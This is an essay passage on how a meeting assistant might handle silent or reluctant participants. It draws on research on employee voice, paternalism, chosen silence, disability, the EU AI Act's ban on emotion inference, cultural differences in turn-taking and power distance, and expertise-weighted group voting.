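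A reader's notes on *Implicit voice theories* (2012) list five assumptions people make about speaking up to a boss: the boss identifies with whatever they want to criticize, they need solid data or a solution before they speak, they must not go over the boss's head, they must not embarrass the boss, and speaking up will hurt their careers.

In the product meeting, these rules could leave the junior engineer with no acceptable way to object. Raising his concern about the component in front of the team would embarrass the director, and taking it to her superior would bypass her. He could talk to her alone, but he has only one failed cold test and thinks he needs more data.

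Someone who stays silent may not feel afraid to speak. Detert and Edmondson, quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, write that sometimes "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place." If the assistant privately asked him whether he was afraid, he could honestly answer no.

According to *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work* (Glassenberg, 2012), employees internalize these beliefs from dealing with authority over time. The junior engineer's rules may therefore come from an earlier boss, and he may never have tested them on his current one, though they could still be correct. The assistant could ask the director before the meeting whether she wants to hear about a risk that only one test supports, and pass her answer on to everyone. It should not tell the engineer that speaking is safe, because it doesn't know whether it is.

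### What counts as paternalism

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin defines paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy without their consent, and only because one believes this will promote their welfare, interests or values.

Unlike an open invitation to speak, a cold call arguably interferes with the junior engineer, because he must either answer or visibly refuse. If he had asked the assistant beforehand to call on him whenever he went quiet, the call would put him under the same pressure but would not be paternalistic, because he had agreed to it.

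Dworkin distinguishes soft from hard paternalism with John Stuart Mill's example of someone about to cross a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist would stop the person only to find out whether they know about the damage, and would let them go if they still wanted to cross. A hard paternalist thinks it may sometimes be right to stop them even then. The philosopher Joel Feinberg defended the soft version, which lets others supply information or point out a mistake in reasoning but requires them to respect the voluntary choice that follows.

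A soft paternalist assistant might privately tell the junior engineer that the director has asked to hear about risks, including uncertain ones. If he still wanted to stay quiet, it would leave him alone. A hard paternalist assistant would call on him anyway because it thought being noticed would be good for his career.

The legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin rejects the condition about motive. In her 2000 account, people act paternalistically when they substitute their own judgment or agency for someone else's, on a matter that is properly the other person's to control, because they think their own is better. The wrong lies in the disrespect this shows, so her account covers some cases that Dworkin's leaves out, such as those where the aim is to benefit a third party.

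### His good, the group's information and fairness

If the assistant presses the junior engineer to speak because practice will build his confidence, it acts wrongly on both accounts for the same reason. It is interfering for his own good in a matter that is his to decide. A teacher who cold calls students can at least appeal to a duty to develop them, but nobody in the product meeting asked the assistant to improve the junior engineer.

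The assistant might instead call on him because the team needs to know about the component. That isn't paternalistic under Dworkin's definition, since the purpose is to help the team. Under Shiffrin's, it is paternalistic if the assistant overrides the engineer's judgment about his own affairs. Asking for his test results doesn't do that, because the firm pays him to run the tests and the results aren't a private matter. But if the assistant suspects that he is worried about his standing, and calls on him because it has concluded that he exaggerates the danger to it, the assistant replaces his judgment with its own on a risk that he alone will bear.

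Even if the question isn't paternalistic, the assistant would be using him as a means to the group's ends, which needs its own justification. An employee agrees to serve the firm's ends to some extent, and this justifies asking for test results far more than asking for his personal opinion of the director's plan. It also matters how important the information is and whether the firm could get it in a way that exposes him less. If every failed test had to go into a shared report before the meeting, the team would learn about the failure without him having to raise it in front of the director.

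In fairness, the junior engineer is owed a turn, but people can usually decline what they are owed. If the assistant insisted that he take his turn, it would again be acting for his own good against his wishes. Fairness to the others is a better reason to ask him to speak. If the designer always has to deliver bad news, the rest of the team benefits while one person takes the risk. A round in which all five people name a possible problem spreads that risk, and it seems reasonable to expect everyone to take part occasionally. Spreading the risk would not justify singling out the junior engineer.

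A round in which anyone may pass is close to what the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call a nudge, a way of arranging choices that predictably changes behavior without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. An open invitation requires people to opt in to speaking, while a round requires them to opt out. More people will probably speak in the round, partly because people tend to stick with the default.

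Dworkin doubts that most nudges interfere with liberty enough to be paternalistic in his sense, but he takes seriously the objection that people may not know about them. The assistant could go round the table without explaining why, say that it does this so that quieter people will speak, or add that many people find it harder to pass than to ignore an open invitation. Dworkin cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default worked just as well after people learned that someone had chosen it because it is usually effective. The same may not be true in a meeting, but the result weakens the excuse for hiding the method.

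### Silence as something a person does

These arguments treat silence as the absence of a contribution, but several political theorists object that it can be a contribution itself. *Deliberate Silences* (Jungkunz, 2013) defends silence that people choose in order to communicate, protest or listen. One of its examples is the Day of Silence, when American students refuse to speak in protest against the abuse of gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people. An assistant that kept inviting one of these students into the discussion would be asking that student to give up the protest.

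Rollo (2016), in *Everyday Deeds*, argues that making speech the standard form of participation can dominate people who are unwilling or unable to speak. He describes a "deliberative ultimatum", in which vulnerable people must choose between the risks of joining a public dialogue and the risks of withdrawing from it. His examples include Indigenous people who refuse to deliberate and disabled people who act politically without speaking. A cold call gives the junior engineer a small version of this choice, because he can object in front of the director or appear to have no objection. He might prefer to object without speaking, by refusing to sign the safety form for the release.

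The political scientist Michael MacKenzie and a co-author distinguish participation from thoughtfulness and argue that some non-participation is democratically justified if people have reflected on it. By that standard, the junior engineer's refusal to discuss a decision he thinks the director has already made could be defensible, but staying silent because he hadn't read the agenda would not be.

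But when people stay silent, others decide what the silence means. Sean Gray makes this argument in *The Nature of Silence and its Democratic Possibilities* (Brito Vieira, Jung and colleagues, 2019). He uses a story by Albert Camus about workers who return from a failed strike and don't speak to their boss. The boss thinks they are sulking, while the workers feel there is nothing left to say. Gray points out that people can't ask a question or make an argument by staying silent, and that powerful people can read whatever suits them into the silence. The director could report that nobody objected to Friday, even if two people had kept quiet in protest.

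Theo Jung, writing in the same exchange, explains why this danger is greater for junior people. Silence conveys a message only when someone expected speech. If a party leader says nothing on a major issue, journalists ask why, but hardly anyone notices when an ordinary member of parliament does the same. Jungkunz's example of an effective silent protester is likewise a talkative student whose teachers rely on her. The senior engineer could therefore make a point by refusing to endorse the release. The junior engineer usually says little, so his refusal to speak would look like his usual silence.

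Jungkunz considers the most important kind of deliberate silence to be "silent yielding", in which privileged people hold back, listen and are willing to change as a result. In the product meeting, the director is the main person who should yield in this way. An assistant that prompted anyone who spoke less than an equal share would undermine this by urging her to speak again just as she began to listen.

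### When hierarchy shapes what people want

The strongest objection to defending chosen silence is that the choice may not be free. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person has adjusted it to bad options. Gray borrows Martha Nussbaum's example of a middle-class woman raised to be silent and never to question male authority. She may sincerely say that she prefers not to speak, but Gray doubts that her silence conveys anything authentic, and adds that an audience can't reliably tell whether a silence is free.

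If that is right, the assistant can't take the junior engineer's "I'd rather not" at face value, but that alone doesn't mean it should call on him. If nobody can tell which silences are freely chosen, the assistant can't tell which ones to override. The argument would also apply to every quiet person with a boss, including the analyst, so none of their refusals would count. People can also learn to speak up because of hierarchy, as in a firm where ambitious employees learn to comment on everything.

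Adaptation and fear also call for different responses. If the junior engineer wants to object but expects a bad performance review, his preferences have not adapted. He still wants the component fixed, but he also wants to keep his job. Forcing him to speak would expose him to the threat without removing it. It would be better to change his options, for instance by having the director ask everyone to list risks in writing before she states her view.

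The assistant can roughly test whether danger is keeping him quiet by offering him a safer route and accurate information about how the director will use what he writes. If he then raises the objection, the danger was probably keeping him quiet. If he still declines, the assistant has more reason to respect his answer, although a deeply adapted preference could survive the test, and he may simply not trust the route. Even when a preference for silence has an unjust origin, the person now has to live with it, and breaking it in public may humiliate them without undoing the injustice. Gray himself recommends making sure that people can clarify and contest how others interpret their silence, which requires giving them an opportunity to speak rather than ordering them to.

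Overriding a refusal is easier to justify when silence endangers someone else. If the component could burn a customer, the junior engineer has a duty to report the failed test even if he would rather not. He has this duty whether his reluctance comes from hierarchy, shyness or laziness, so explaining it doesn't require the theory of adaptive preferences. The duty also doesn't require him to speak in the meeting if a written report would do.

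An assistant that the director installed is badly placed to decide that an employee's stated preference for silence isn't really his own, because she and the firm benefit from what he knows. If the assistant were instructed to treat every refusal as a sign of oppression, the director would have a respectable excuse for extracting information from her staff.

### When speaking itself is the exposure

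For some people, the difficulty is partly speaking itself. In 2015, Jackson, Yaruss and colleagues studied how adults who stutter anticipate stuttering. Participants often sensed a stutter before anyone could hear it, and some responded by changing the word or staying quiet. Taking turns around the group is fairly gentle for most people, but it gives people who stutter time to anticipate their turn. An opening round of names may be worse, because they can't replace their own name with an easier word.

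Joshua St. Pierre, a philosopher who stutters, has argued that listeners help create the disability by expecting speech to flow at a certain pace. If so, part of the remedy is to change how the group listens. Even an equal limit of one minute each gives someone who stutters less room to say the same thing. When a speaker has a block and is silently trying to start a word, voice software can also mistake the silence for the end of a turn.

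Sending everyone who finds meetings difficult to the chat would be a mistake. Howard and Sedgewick surveyed 245 autistic adults in 2021 about how they liked to communicate. Phone calls were unpopular, but for work, people favored both written messages and talking face to face. An autistic designer might be happy to discuss the component in person but dislike a question that comes without warning or is too vague to answer.

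Tsedal Neeley's 2013 study of a French technology company that had made English its common language found that non-native speakers felt they had lost status, however fluent they were. Those who rated their English as average were the most anxious, even more than those who rated it lowest. An assistant that picked out the weakest speakers for help would therefore overlook many of the most anxious people and annoy others who were managing well.

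No one in these groups should have to disclose a condition to get a reasonable way of taking part. The assistant could send the question early and let everyone choose whether to answer aloud or in writing. It could also let anyone turn off direct questions without giving a reason. If it offered these choices only to people it suspected were struggling, the offer would expose them.

### Reading feelings from a face, a voice or a message

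Using an assistant to detect who is afraid is often illegal in the European Union. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act prohibits selling, deploying or using an AI system to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025 and has no exception for workers who consent, so the junior engineer could not lawfully opt in to having the assistant check his face for anxiety.

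The European Commission published guidelines on the ban the same month. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. The Commission reads the ban as covering inferences from biometric data, which include facial expressions, voice, posture and the way a person types. One of its examples of a prohibited system is very close to a group assistant. It infers a team's emotional tone from voices and images in hybrid video calls, with the seemingly kind purpose of improving social awareness and preventing conflict.

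The safety exception is narrow. The Commission does not accept general monitoring of stress or burnout as a safety reason. A system may notice a plainly visible expression or gesture as long as it doesn't infer an emotion from it. An assistant could note that the junior engineer had raised his hand or switched on his microphone, but could not conclude from a shaking voice that he was frightened. Whether it could guess that he wants to speak is less clear, because the article mentions only emotions, and a wish is closer to an intention than to an emotion.

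Written text is mostly outside the ban. According to the guidelines, the content of a message isn't biometric data, so the article doesn't prohibit an assistant from inferring that "fine, do what you like" expresses resignation. The same reasoning would seem to allow it to analyze the words in a transcript but not the speaker's tone. Data protection law still applies, and the Act has separate rules for systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behavior.

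Even accurate emotion detection would be a poor guide to why someone is quiet. In a second study by Kirrane and colleagues, 142 people who worked in addiction treatment imagined staying silent for each of the three motives. Their average fear rating was 3.45 for defensive silence and 2.93 for each of the other two, with standard deviations of about 1.5. The ratings overlapped so much that an assistant that knew exactly how afraid the junior engineer was would still often misjudge his reason. Guesses from text are even less reliable, because someone writing briefly in a second language can seem annoyed. The assistant could instead ask him privately whether he wants to add anything, treat "no" as an ordinary answer, and not report it to the director.

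## Does equal participation mean the same thing across cultures?

In many offices, it is considerate to invite someone to speak once and accept a "no". In others, people may expect a second invitation, or find it rude that anyone asked. A group assistant that doesn't know these conventions can easily misjudge whether a group is leaving someone out. It can also make mistakes by assuming that everyone from a country shares the same conventions.

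### How long people wait before answering

Some habits of conversation are widespread. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers et al., 2009) used video recordings of everyday conversations in ten languages, including those of small indigenous communities, to measure the time between a yes-or-no question and its answer. In all ten, people generally avoided talking over one another and left little silence between turns. The average gap was 208 milliseconds, about a fifth of a second, according to a later overview, *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*.

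Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, list the average for each language.

| Language | Spoken mainly in | Average gap (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Japan | 7 |
| Tzeltal | Mexico | 67 |
| Yélî Dnye | Papua New Guinea | 71 |
| Dutch | Netherlands | 108 |
| Korean | Korea | 182 |
| English | Many countries | 236 |
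| Italian | Italy | 309 |
| Lao | Laos | 419 |
| ǂĀkhoe Haiǁom | Namibia | 423 |
| Danish | Denmark | 468 |

The order doesn't fit the stereotype of hesitant East Asians and quick Westerners. But small differences in the table mean little, because the result also depends on how researchers measure a gap. Levinson and Torreira list other studies in which the English average is 410 to 480 milliseconds, so two studies of English can differ by as much as English and Danish do here.

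Some communities leave longer pauses. *Expanded transition spaces*, a study of conversations in the Australian Aboriginal language Garrwa, cites an average of 750 milliseconds between 62 questions and their answers. That is about 50% longer than the slowest average in the table, although the methods differed.

Stivers and colleagues think people are so sensitive to tempo that they experience a fraction of a second as a dramatic difference in style. Such differences might also affect who gets to speak in a mixed group. If the designer is used to waiting half a second and the senior engineer a tenth, the senior engineer will often start before the designer thinks it is polite to begin. An assistant could help by pausing for a few seconds before moving to the next item.

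Across the languages, people took longer to contradict what a question suggested than to confirm it, and this finding may matter more for the product meeting. If the director asks, "So we're fine for Friday?", the quick answers will tend to be "yes", and an assistant that records agreement after the first two may miss a slower "no". However, the timing of answers in casual conversation can't show whether people think a junior member should contradict a boss.

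### When silence is the proper response

The anthropologist Keith Basso studied when people choose not to speak. He did 16 months of fieldwork between 1964 and 1969 in Cibecue, a Western Apache settlement of about 800 people in Arizona. Popular writers had attributed the supposed silence of American Indians to "instinctive dignity" or a lack of personal warmth. In *To Give up on Words*, Basso (1970) rejected these explanations and described six situations in which people in Cibecue thought it right to stay silent.

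One was meeting a stranger. A man told Basso about a four-man cattle crew in which two members who had never met did not speak to each other for three days. On the fourth night, one told the other he had been watching him and knew he was all right, and after that they talked a lot. Nobody had introduced them, because people in Cibecue considered introductions presumptuous. They suspected that strangers who started talking quickly wanted something or were drunk. In such a group, a facilitator's opening round of introductions would rush something that people prefer to do in their own time.

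Another was the return of children from boarding school. The children did nearly all the talking, and two or three days could pass before their parents tried to have a long conversation with them. The parents were listening for signs that the school had changed their children. A chart of speaking times would have made the parents look excluded, although they had the authority and were quiet on purpose.

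The other situations were early courtship, facing someone in a rage, being with the recently bereaved, and being with a patient during a curing ceremony. Basso argued that in all six, people were unsure how someone would behave or how to behave towards them. He suggested that this uncertainty might explain silence in other societies too. The same could happen in an office, where a new employee may say little until they know what kind of person the director is.

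However, Basso left out silence as a sign of respect for authority because his data on it were incomplete, so his explanation doesn't cover the case that matters most here. His example of the enraged person also shows that people can stay quiet out of both cultural rule and fear, since they explained the shared rule by saying that an angry person might hurt them.

Susan Philips found that who joins a conversation can depend on its form. She studied children from the Warm Springs Reservation in Oregon, who took little part in ordinary classroom discussion. In *Participant structures and communicative competence* (1972), she argued that the children and their teachers had different assumptions about how people organize talk. The children were reluctant to speak alone in front of the class when a teacher called on them, but they joined in more readily in group projects they ran themselves. A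 teacher who saw them only in class discussion could have concluded that they were shy or hadn't understood. In *Some sources of cultural variability in the regulation of talk*, Philips noted that recent research on the structure of talk had focused mainly on white middle-class speakers. Designers who relied on such research could easily mistake one group's habits for good conversation in general.

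### Does talking help everyone think?

Many American teachers have assumed that talking makes students think better. The social psychologist Heejung Kim quotes a newspaper report about a professor who made speaking up part of the grade and expected his Asian students to get used to it. In *We Talk, Therefore We Think?* (2002), Kim tested whether talking affects everyone's thinking in the same way.

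Students worked alone on puzzles, finding the missing figure in a grid of abstract shapes. They sometimes described their thoughts aloud as they worked. In the third study, half of them recited the alphabet instead, which occupies the inner voice people use to think in words. All the participants were native English speakers.

| Average number of puzzles solved | East Asian Americans, not told to talk | East Asian Americans, talking | European Americans, not told to talk | European Americans, talking |
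|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, thoughts aloud (of 20) | 12.35 | 9.24 | 9.35 | 9.76 |
| Study 2, thoughts aloud (of 10) | 5.27 | 4.45 | 3.30 | 4.17 |
| Study 3, thoughts aloud (of 10) | 6.18 | 4.73 | 4.85 | 5.30 |
| Study 3, alphabet (of 10) | 5.50 | 5.09 | 5.05 | 3.73 |

East Asian Americans did worse in all three studies when they had to describe their thoughts, while European Americans did no worse or slightly better. In the first study, East Asian Americans solved three more puzzles on average than European Americans when everyone could work as they liked, but this lead disappeared when everyone had to talk. Reciting the alphabet significantly hurt only the European Americans' performance. Kim concluded that European Americans relied more on inner speech, so they could voice their thoughts without much extra work. However, the difference in how much reciting the alphabet hurt each group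 was only marginally significant (p = 0.09).

Nervousness probably doesn't explain the first result. Participants were alone in the room, and a mood questionnaire showed no sign that talking made the East Asian Americans more anxious. In a follow-up, *Culture and the Cognitive and Neuroendocrine Responses to Speech*, talking impaired East Asian and East Asian American participants only when the task was difficult.

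The experiments don't show that such people think worse in discussions, because describing a half-finished thought about a visual puzzle isn't much like telling a meeting about a failed test. They do undermine the idea that someone who isn't talking isn't thinking. In the product meeting, they support a few minutes of silent writing before anyone speaks, which would help anyone who needs to finish a thought first, without the assistant having to guess from people's ancestry who that is. In the second study, participants' beliefs about whether talking helps thinking correlated with how talking affected them (0.39). This partly reflects the difference between the two groups, and answers to the belief questions weren't very consistent with one another, but it is a reason to ask people how they prefer to work.

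### What a power-distance score can predict

Managers often attribute silence in front of a boss to power distance, the degree to which people accept unequal power as normal. The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede gave countries power-distance scores based on surveys of IBM employees around 1970. The score combines how often employees are afraid to disagree with their managers, how they think their own manager makes decisions, and how they would prefer a manager to make them. A high score can therefore reflect fear as well as acceptance, which have different implications for an AI assistant.

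*Breaking the Silence Culture* (Huang, Van de Vliert and Van der Vegt, 2005) tested whether employees in countries with high scores keep more opinions to themselves. It used a 1997 survey of 136,018 people in 421 units of one multinational company across 24 countries. The survey asked 21 questions on subjects such as how well local managers followed through on decisions, and each allowed the answer "no opinion". The researchers treated the share of such answers as a measure of withholding. In the average unit it was 14 percent, or about three of the 21 questions.

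Employees in countries with high power distance chose "no opinion" more often, but the relationship was weak, and Huang and colleagues call their hypothesis only marginally supported. Power distance explained 2 percent of the variation between units after they accounted for national wealth, individualism and several other factors. How the units were run explained another 16 percent. This included how much employees took part in formal activities, such as quality meetings, and how open they thought their managers were to new ideas and criticism.

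The two features of a unit also interacted. In the next table, a more negative number means that formal activities were associated with fewer "no opinion" answers.

| Country's power distance | Managers seen as less open | Managers seen as more open |
|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.32 | −0.50 |
| High | −0.10 (not significant) | −0.29 |

In countries with high power distance, formal activities made a clear difference only where people also thought managers welcomed their views. If the same is true of meetings, an assistant that asks each person in turn to speak will achieve little in such a country unless the director has shown that she wants honest answers.

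The link between open managers and fewer "no opinion" answers did not differ significantly with power distance. If employees in high power-distance countries simply preferred to leave opinions to their bosses, an open manager should have made less difference to them. With only 24 countries, the study could have missed such an effect, but it does not support the idea that these employees want to stay silent.

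"No opinion" is an imperfect measure of silence. Some questions were about how the company's products compared with competitors', and many employees may not have known the answer. The survey was also anonymous, so it can't show what people would say in front of a boss.

### Why a country's average says little about one person

Even if the measure were perfect, the results would barely help predict what the junior engineer will do. Only about 9 percent of the variation in withholding was between units, and that includes all the variation between countries. Power distance explained about 2 percent of this between-unit variation, or roughly 0.2 percent of the total.

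Suppose one employee comes from a country one standard deviation above the average in power distance and another from a country one standard deviation below it. If withholding is roughly normally distributed, the first would withhold more about 52 times in 100, so an assistant that guessed from country alone would do little better than chance. Job level explained about 2.6 percent of the differences between individuals, more than ten times as much as power distance did, though this may be partly because junior staff knew less about the company.

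The scores are open to doubt. In a 2002 critique of Hofstede's work, the management scholar Brendan McSweeney pointed out that all the respondents worked for IBM and that some countries had very few of them. The two surveys in Pakistan covered 37 and 70 people. Hofstede had argued that IBM employees were so similar in other ways that any remaining differences must be national. McSweeney replied that IBM's offices did not share a single company culture, and that people who choose to work for a foreign computer company may not be typical of their country. He also objected to treating a whole nation as having one culture. Hofstede warned against using country scores to describe individuals, but trainers and software designers can easily forget this.

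Knoll, Götz and colleagues (2021), in *International Differences in Employee Silence Motives*, surveyed 8,222 people in 33 countries about silence from fear, resignation, concern for others and self-interest. These motives were related to power distance and some other cultural measures, but the differences between countries did not necessarily match cultural stereotypes. Knoll and colleagues concluded that culture and silence are related in a more complex way than people commonly assume.

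In the South Korean experiment with the AI relay, for example, the juniors typed slightly more than an equal share when no AI was involved, even though Korea's power-distance score is well above that of the United States. An assistant that treated them as quiet would have been wrong. They were strangers playing a role, though, so real juniors may be more cautious.

### Deference, indirectness and language

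Country scores are a poor guide to individuals, but colleagues from different cultures can still misunderstand each other about how to disagree. Brett, Behfar and Kern described several such cases in *Managing Multicultural Teams* (2006), a *Harvard Business Review* article based on interviews with managers and team members. An American manager working with a Japanese team found serious flaws in a computer system and e-mailed everyone about them. Her American boss was grateful, but her Japanese colleagues were embarrassed and began giving her less access to people and information. The article suggests she would have done better to ask what would happen if part of the system failed, even though she already knew it was failing.

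This creates a problem for an assistant that takes notes. If the junior engineer asks, "What would happen if the component failed in the cold?", a summary may record this as a question, though colleagues who share his conventions would have heard a warning. The assistant could ask him privately whether to list it as a concern. It shouldn't decide this for him, because he may have phrased it as a question so that he could back down.

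Others may also mistake polite wording for doubt. In the same article, a Mexican team member said he had learned to phrase things as questions out of humility, and that his American colleagues took this as a sign that he didn't know what he was talking about. According to status characteristics theory, this impression would make them take his next contribution less seriously.

Limited fluency can look much like deference. *Talk and Let Talk* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) examines how proficiency in a team's language affects whether people speak up and how competent they seem to others. A non-native speaker may still be preparing a sentence when the discussion moves on, while someone who defers to the director may have a sentence ready and hold it back. Different changes to the meeting should help in each case.

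| Change to the meeting | If language is the obstacle | If deference is the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Send the question a day early | Should help a lot | Probably helps little |
| Let people answer in their first language | Should help a lot | Probably helps little |
| Have the director leave for ten minutes | Probably helps little | Should help a lot |
| Have the director ask for objections first | May help a little | Should help if people believe her |

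Someone can face both obstacles, and a person embarrassed about their English may be more embarrassed in front of the boss. Trying these changes with the whole team would still be fairer than judging people by their accents. AI translation could remove much of the language problem, but it could also change how strongly someone seems to disagree. If the engineer writes a cautious question and the assistant translates it as "the component isn't ready", he will seem to have challenged the director directly.

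### Typed meetings in Singapore and the United States

A tool that reduced status effects in one country might fail in another if those effects depended entirely on culture. Researchers tested this in the 1990s by running matching experiments with electronic meeting systems in Singapore and the United States. They treated Singapore as a collectivist culture, where people give more weight to the group, and the United States as an individualist one.

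In an early comparison, Watson, Ho and Raman (1994) found that the Singaporean groups agreed more before the meeting and that their level of agreement changed less during it. This makes a system's success harder to judge, because when a group starts in near agreement and ends in agreement, the meeting may have worked well or may have failed to bring out doubts.

In 1998, Tan and colleagues reported experiments in which communicating by computer could reduce status effects in both the United States and Singapore. In another study that year, Tan and a different group of co-authors found that computers weakened the majority's influence on other members in American groups but had no corresponding effect in Singaporean ones. A typed discussion might therefore make it easier to ignore the director's rank in both countries, but do less in Singapore to help someone who disagrees with all their colleagues.

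These experiments can't show that culture caused the differences, because two countries also differ in schooling, language and much else. The groups were also temporary, so nobody had to work for the high-status member afterwards. But the result for status is a good reason not to assume that an anonymous or written channel suits only Western teams.

### Whose conventions does a language model follow?

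The designers of those early systems didn't have to worry about the software's own communication style. A modern assistant rewords messages, writes summaries and decides when to invite someone to speak, and how it does these things can influence how people talk. OpenAI's latest Model Spec requires its models to follow relevant social norms, but members of a culturally mixed team may disagree about which norms are relevant.

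Several studies from 2025 suggest that language models often favor Western or American conventions. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 118 people in India and the United States to write short texts on cultural topics, some with AI suggestions. The suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans'. An assistant that rewords a junior member's message could have a similar effect, for instance by making an indirect objection blunt.

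The language of the conversation can also change an AI's answers. Lu, Song and Zhang found that OpenAI's GPT and the Chinese model ERNIE gave answers that put more weight on relationships with others when used in Chinese than in English. The same assistant might therefore give slightly different advice about speaking up in a firm's Shanghai and London offices, without anyone having chosen this.

Gohari Sadr and colleagues studied taarof, an Iranian form of politeness in which people may refuse an offer they intend to accept, expecting the other person to insist. They wrote 450 role-play scenarios and tested five models on them. Where taarof was appropriate, the models' accuracy was 40 to 48 percent below that of native speakers. Some of the models' answers counted as polite by a standard measure but broke the rules of taarof.

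Newer models may do better, and none of these studies tested an AI that runs a meeting. But even an AI that understands taarof can't always tell whether an Iranian colleague who says "No, please, let the others go first" is being polite before speaking or really refusing. If it accepts the first "no", it may leave out someone who was only being polite, but if it always asks again, it puts pressure on people who meant it. Knowing that the colleague is Iranian isn't enough to decide, because they may have worked abroad for 20 years or have nothing to say.

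### One rule for everyone, or a guess about each person

An assistant that pushes every group towards equal airtime applies one idea of a good meeting to everyone. It treats careful listening as a problem and filling silences as a success. The professor who graded students on speaking up did much the same, and a firm's head office could impose this standard on every branch with a single setting.

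But adapting to each person's presumed culture may be worse. The assistant would have to guess that culture from a name, an accent or an office location, and could infer almost nothing from it about how the person wants to take part. Suppose it decides the junior engineer comes from a hierarchical country, so it lets the director speak first and doesn't ask him for concerns. He may have moved abroad partly because he disliked that kind of workplace, and the assistant would impose it on him again while trying to respect his culture. The director could also avoid changing anything by attributing her team's fear to culture.

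A better approach is for the team to agree on its own conventions. The assistant could ask all five people privately about specific practices, such as whether it should call on people by name or how long it should wait after a question. General questions about culture would be less useful, because someone who values respect for seniority may still want the director to speak last. The assistant should give the group only the totals, although in a team of five even those can sometimes reveal who wanted what.

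A vote can also impose the majority's habits on one person. This matters less if the team votes only on things that everyone has to share, such as the speaking order and the length of pauses. Each person can decide for themselves whether the assistant may call on them by name and whether to answer aloud or in writing. The director needn't see these choices. Since people tend to stick with defaults, the assistant should probably not call on anyone by name until that person allows it.

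Offering both speech and writing helps people who think better in silence or need time with the language, but only if the others take written answers seriously. If the group discusses what people say aloud and skims the rest, the people who write will have less influence than before. The assistant could read out each written point at the same stage as the spoken ones. The results of Kreamer and colleagues suggest that this probably won't help people who are afraid to disagree under their own names.

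The meeting can also be arranged so that nobody has to interpret a polite refusal. After a round of turns, the assistant could pause and ask the whole group whether anyone wants to add something. This gives a colleague who declined out of courtesy a second chance to speak without being asked individually again.

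## Should every voice count equally, or should expertise and stake count for more?

After hearing the junior engineer's objection, the team still has to decide how much it should count. A court hears every witness without believing them all equally. Similarly, the product team could give all five members the same chance to speak and still defer to one of them about the component.

How much weight each person's view should get depends on the question. Whether the component will fail too often is a question of fact, and all five people presumably want the correct answer. Whether a certain risk is worth taking to keep Friday's date depends on whose interests are affected and how much. The case for giving experts extra weight is strong on the first question but much weaker on the second.

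### The best weights for a question of fact

Suppose each member votes that the component is safe or unsafe, and each has some probability p of being right. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if everyone is equally accurate, right more than half the time and independent of the others, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. But members of real groups are rarely equally accurate. Nitzan and Paroush, in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), studied groups whose members share a goal but differ in their ability to see how to reach it, such as three department heads who manage a firm together. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, explain the solution, which is a weighted vote. Each person's weight is

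ln(p / (1 − p))

This rule gives the group the best chance of being right if members judge independently and the two answers are equally likely beforehand. Using it also means treating the two possible mistakes as equally serious.

The fraction inside the logarithm is the odds that the person is right, which are 9 to 1 for someone with an accuracy of 0.9 and 1.5 to 1 for someone with 0.6. By Bayes' rule, the group should multiply the odds of everyone who votes "unsafe" and divide by the odds of everyone who votes "safe". Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so each person adds their weight to one side. Someone who guesses at random has a weight of zero.

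Suppose the junior engineer, who ran the tests, has an accuracy of 0.9 and the other four have 0.6 each. His weight is 2.20 and theirs are 0.41 each, or 1.62 together, so the group should follow him even when all four disagree with him. When they do, the odds in his favor are 9 / 1.5⁴, or about 1.8 to 1, so he is right 64 percent of the time. Overall, the group is right 90 percent of the time because it always follows him.

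With equal votes, the group is right if he is right and at least two of the others agree, or if he is wrong and at least three of the others are right. The probability is 0.9 × 0.821 + 0.1 × 0.475, or about 79 percent, which is 11 percentage points lower than his accuracy alone. Giving expertise more weight in this example would mean giving more weight to the person who spoke second least.

The four colleagues have some weight here but no power, since their votes never change the result. Hearing them can still be useful, because the formula applies to judgments that people have already formed, and the designer might know something that would change the engineer's mind before he votes.

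Weighted voting also doesn't always let one person decide. Shapley and Grofman give the example of a group in which two people are right 90 percent of the time and three are right 60 percent of the time. A simple majority vote would be right 87.7 percent of the time, less often than either expert alone, but a weighted vote would be right 92.7 percent of the time. The weighted vote follows the two experts unless they disagree, in which case the majority of the other three decides.

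The rule changes when one mistake is worse than the other. Suppose releasing a faulty product would be ten times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The team should then release only if the odds that the component is safe exceed 10 to 1, which means that the "safe" votes must outweigh the "unsafe" ones by more than ln 10, or about 2.30. The junior engineer's 2.20 is no longer enough to approve the release if his colleagues are split two against two, so he needs at least three of them to agree with him. With these numbers, his expertise still gives him a veto.

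### Finding out who is right more often

The calculation depends on knowing who the expert is. If the team lets someone with an accuracy of 0.6 decide, it will be right 60 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent under equal voting. Choosing an expert therefore beats equal voting only if the team picks the right person more than about 62 percent of the time. *Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information* (1993) found that, under some assumptions about how skill varies, following the most skilled member is much more likely than simple majority to be the best rule, but a group can do this only if it can identify that member.

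Groups have some ability to recognize expertise. Bunderson (2003), in *Recognizing and utilizing expertise in work groups*, studied self-managed production teams at a large technology firm. Members judged one another's expertise partly by task-related cues, such as experience, and partly by social categories, such as gender and ethnicity. Task-related cues predicted these judgments better in groups that had been together longer and shared decision-making, while social categories predicted them better in newer, more centralized groups. Teams performed better when influence followed the task-related cues, but this is a correlation, and good teams may find it easier to see who knows what.

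Rank is a separate matter from expertise. Washington University in St. Louis' *Work groups perform best when expertise is judged from task-relevant cues* (2004) reports that Bunderson found two routes to influence, recognized expertise and a formal leadership role. So the director could have a lot of influence even if nobody thought she knew much about the component. Her job may well make her the best judge of what customers will tolerate, but it is weak evidence of how well she can judge a cold test. An assistant that weighted opinions by title would turn the usual presumption that senior people are competent into a rule.

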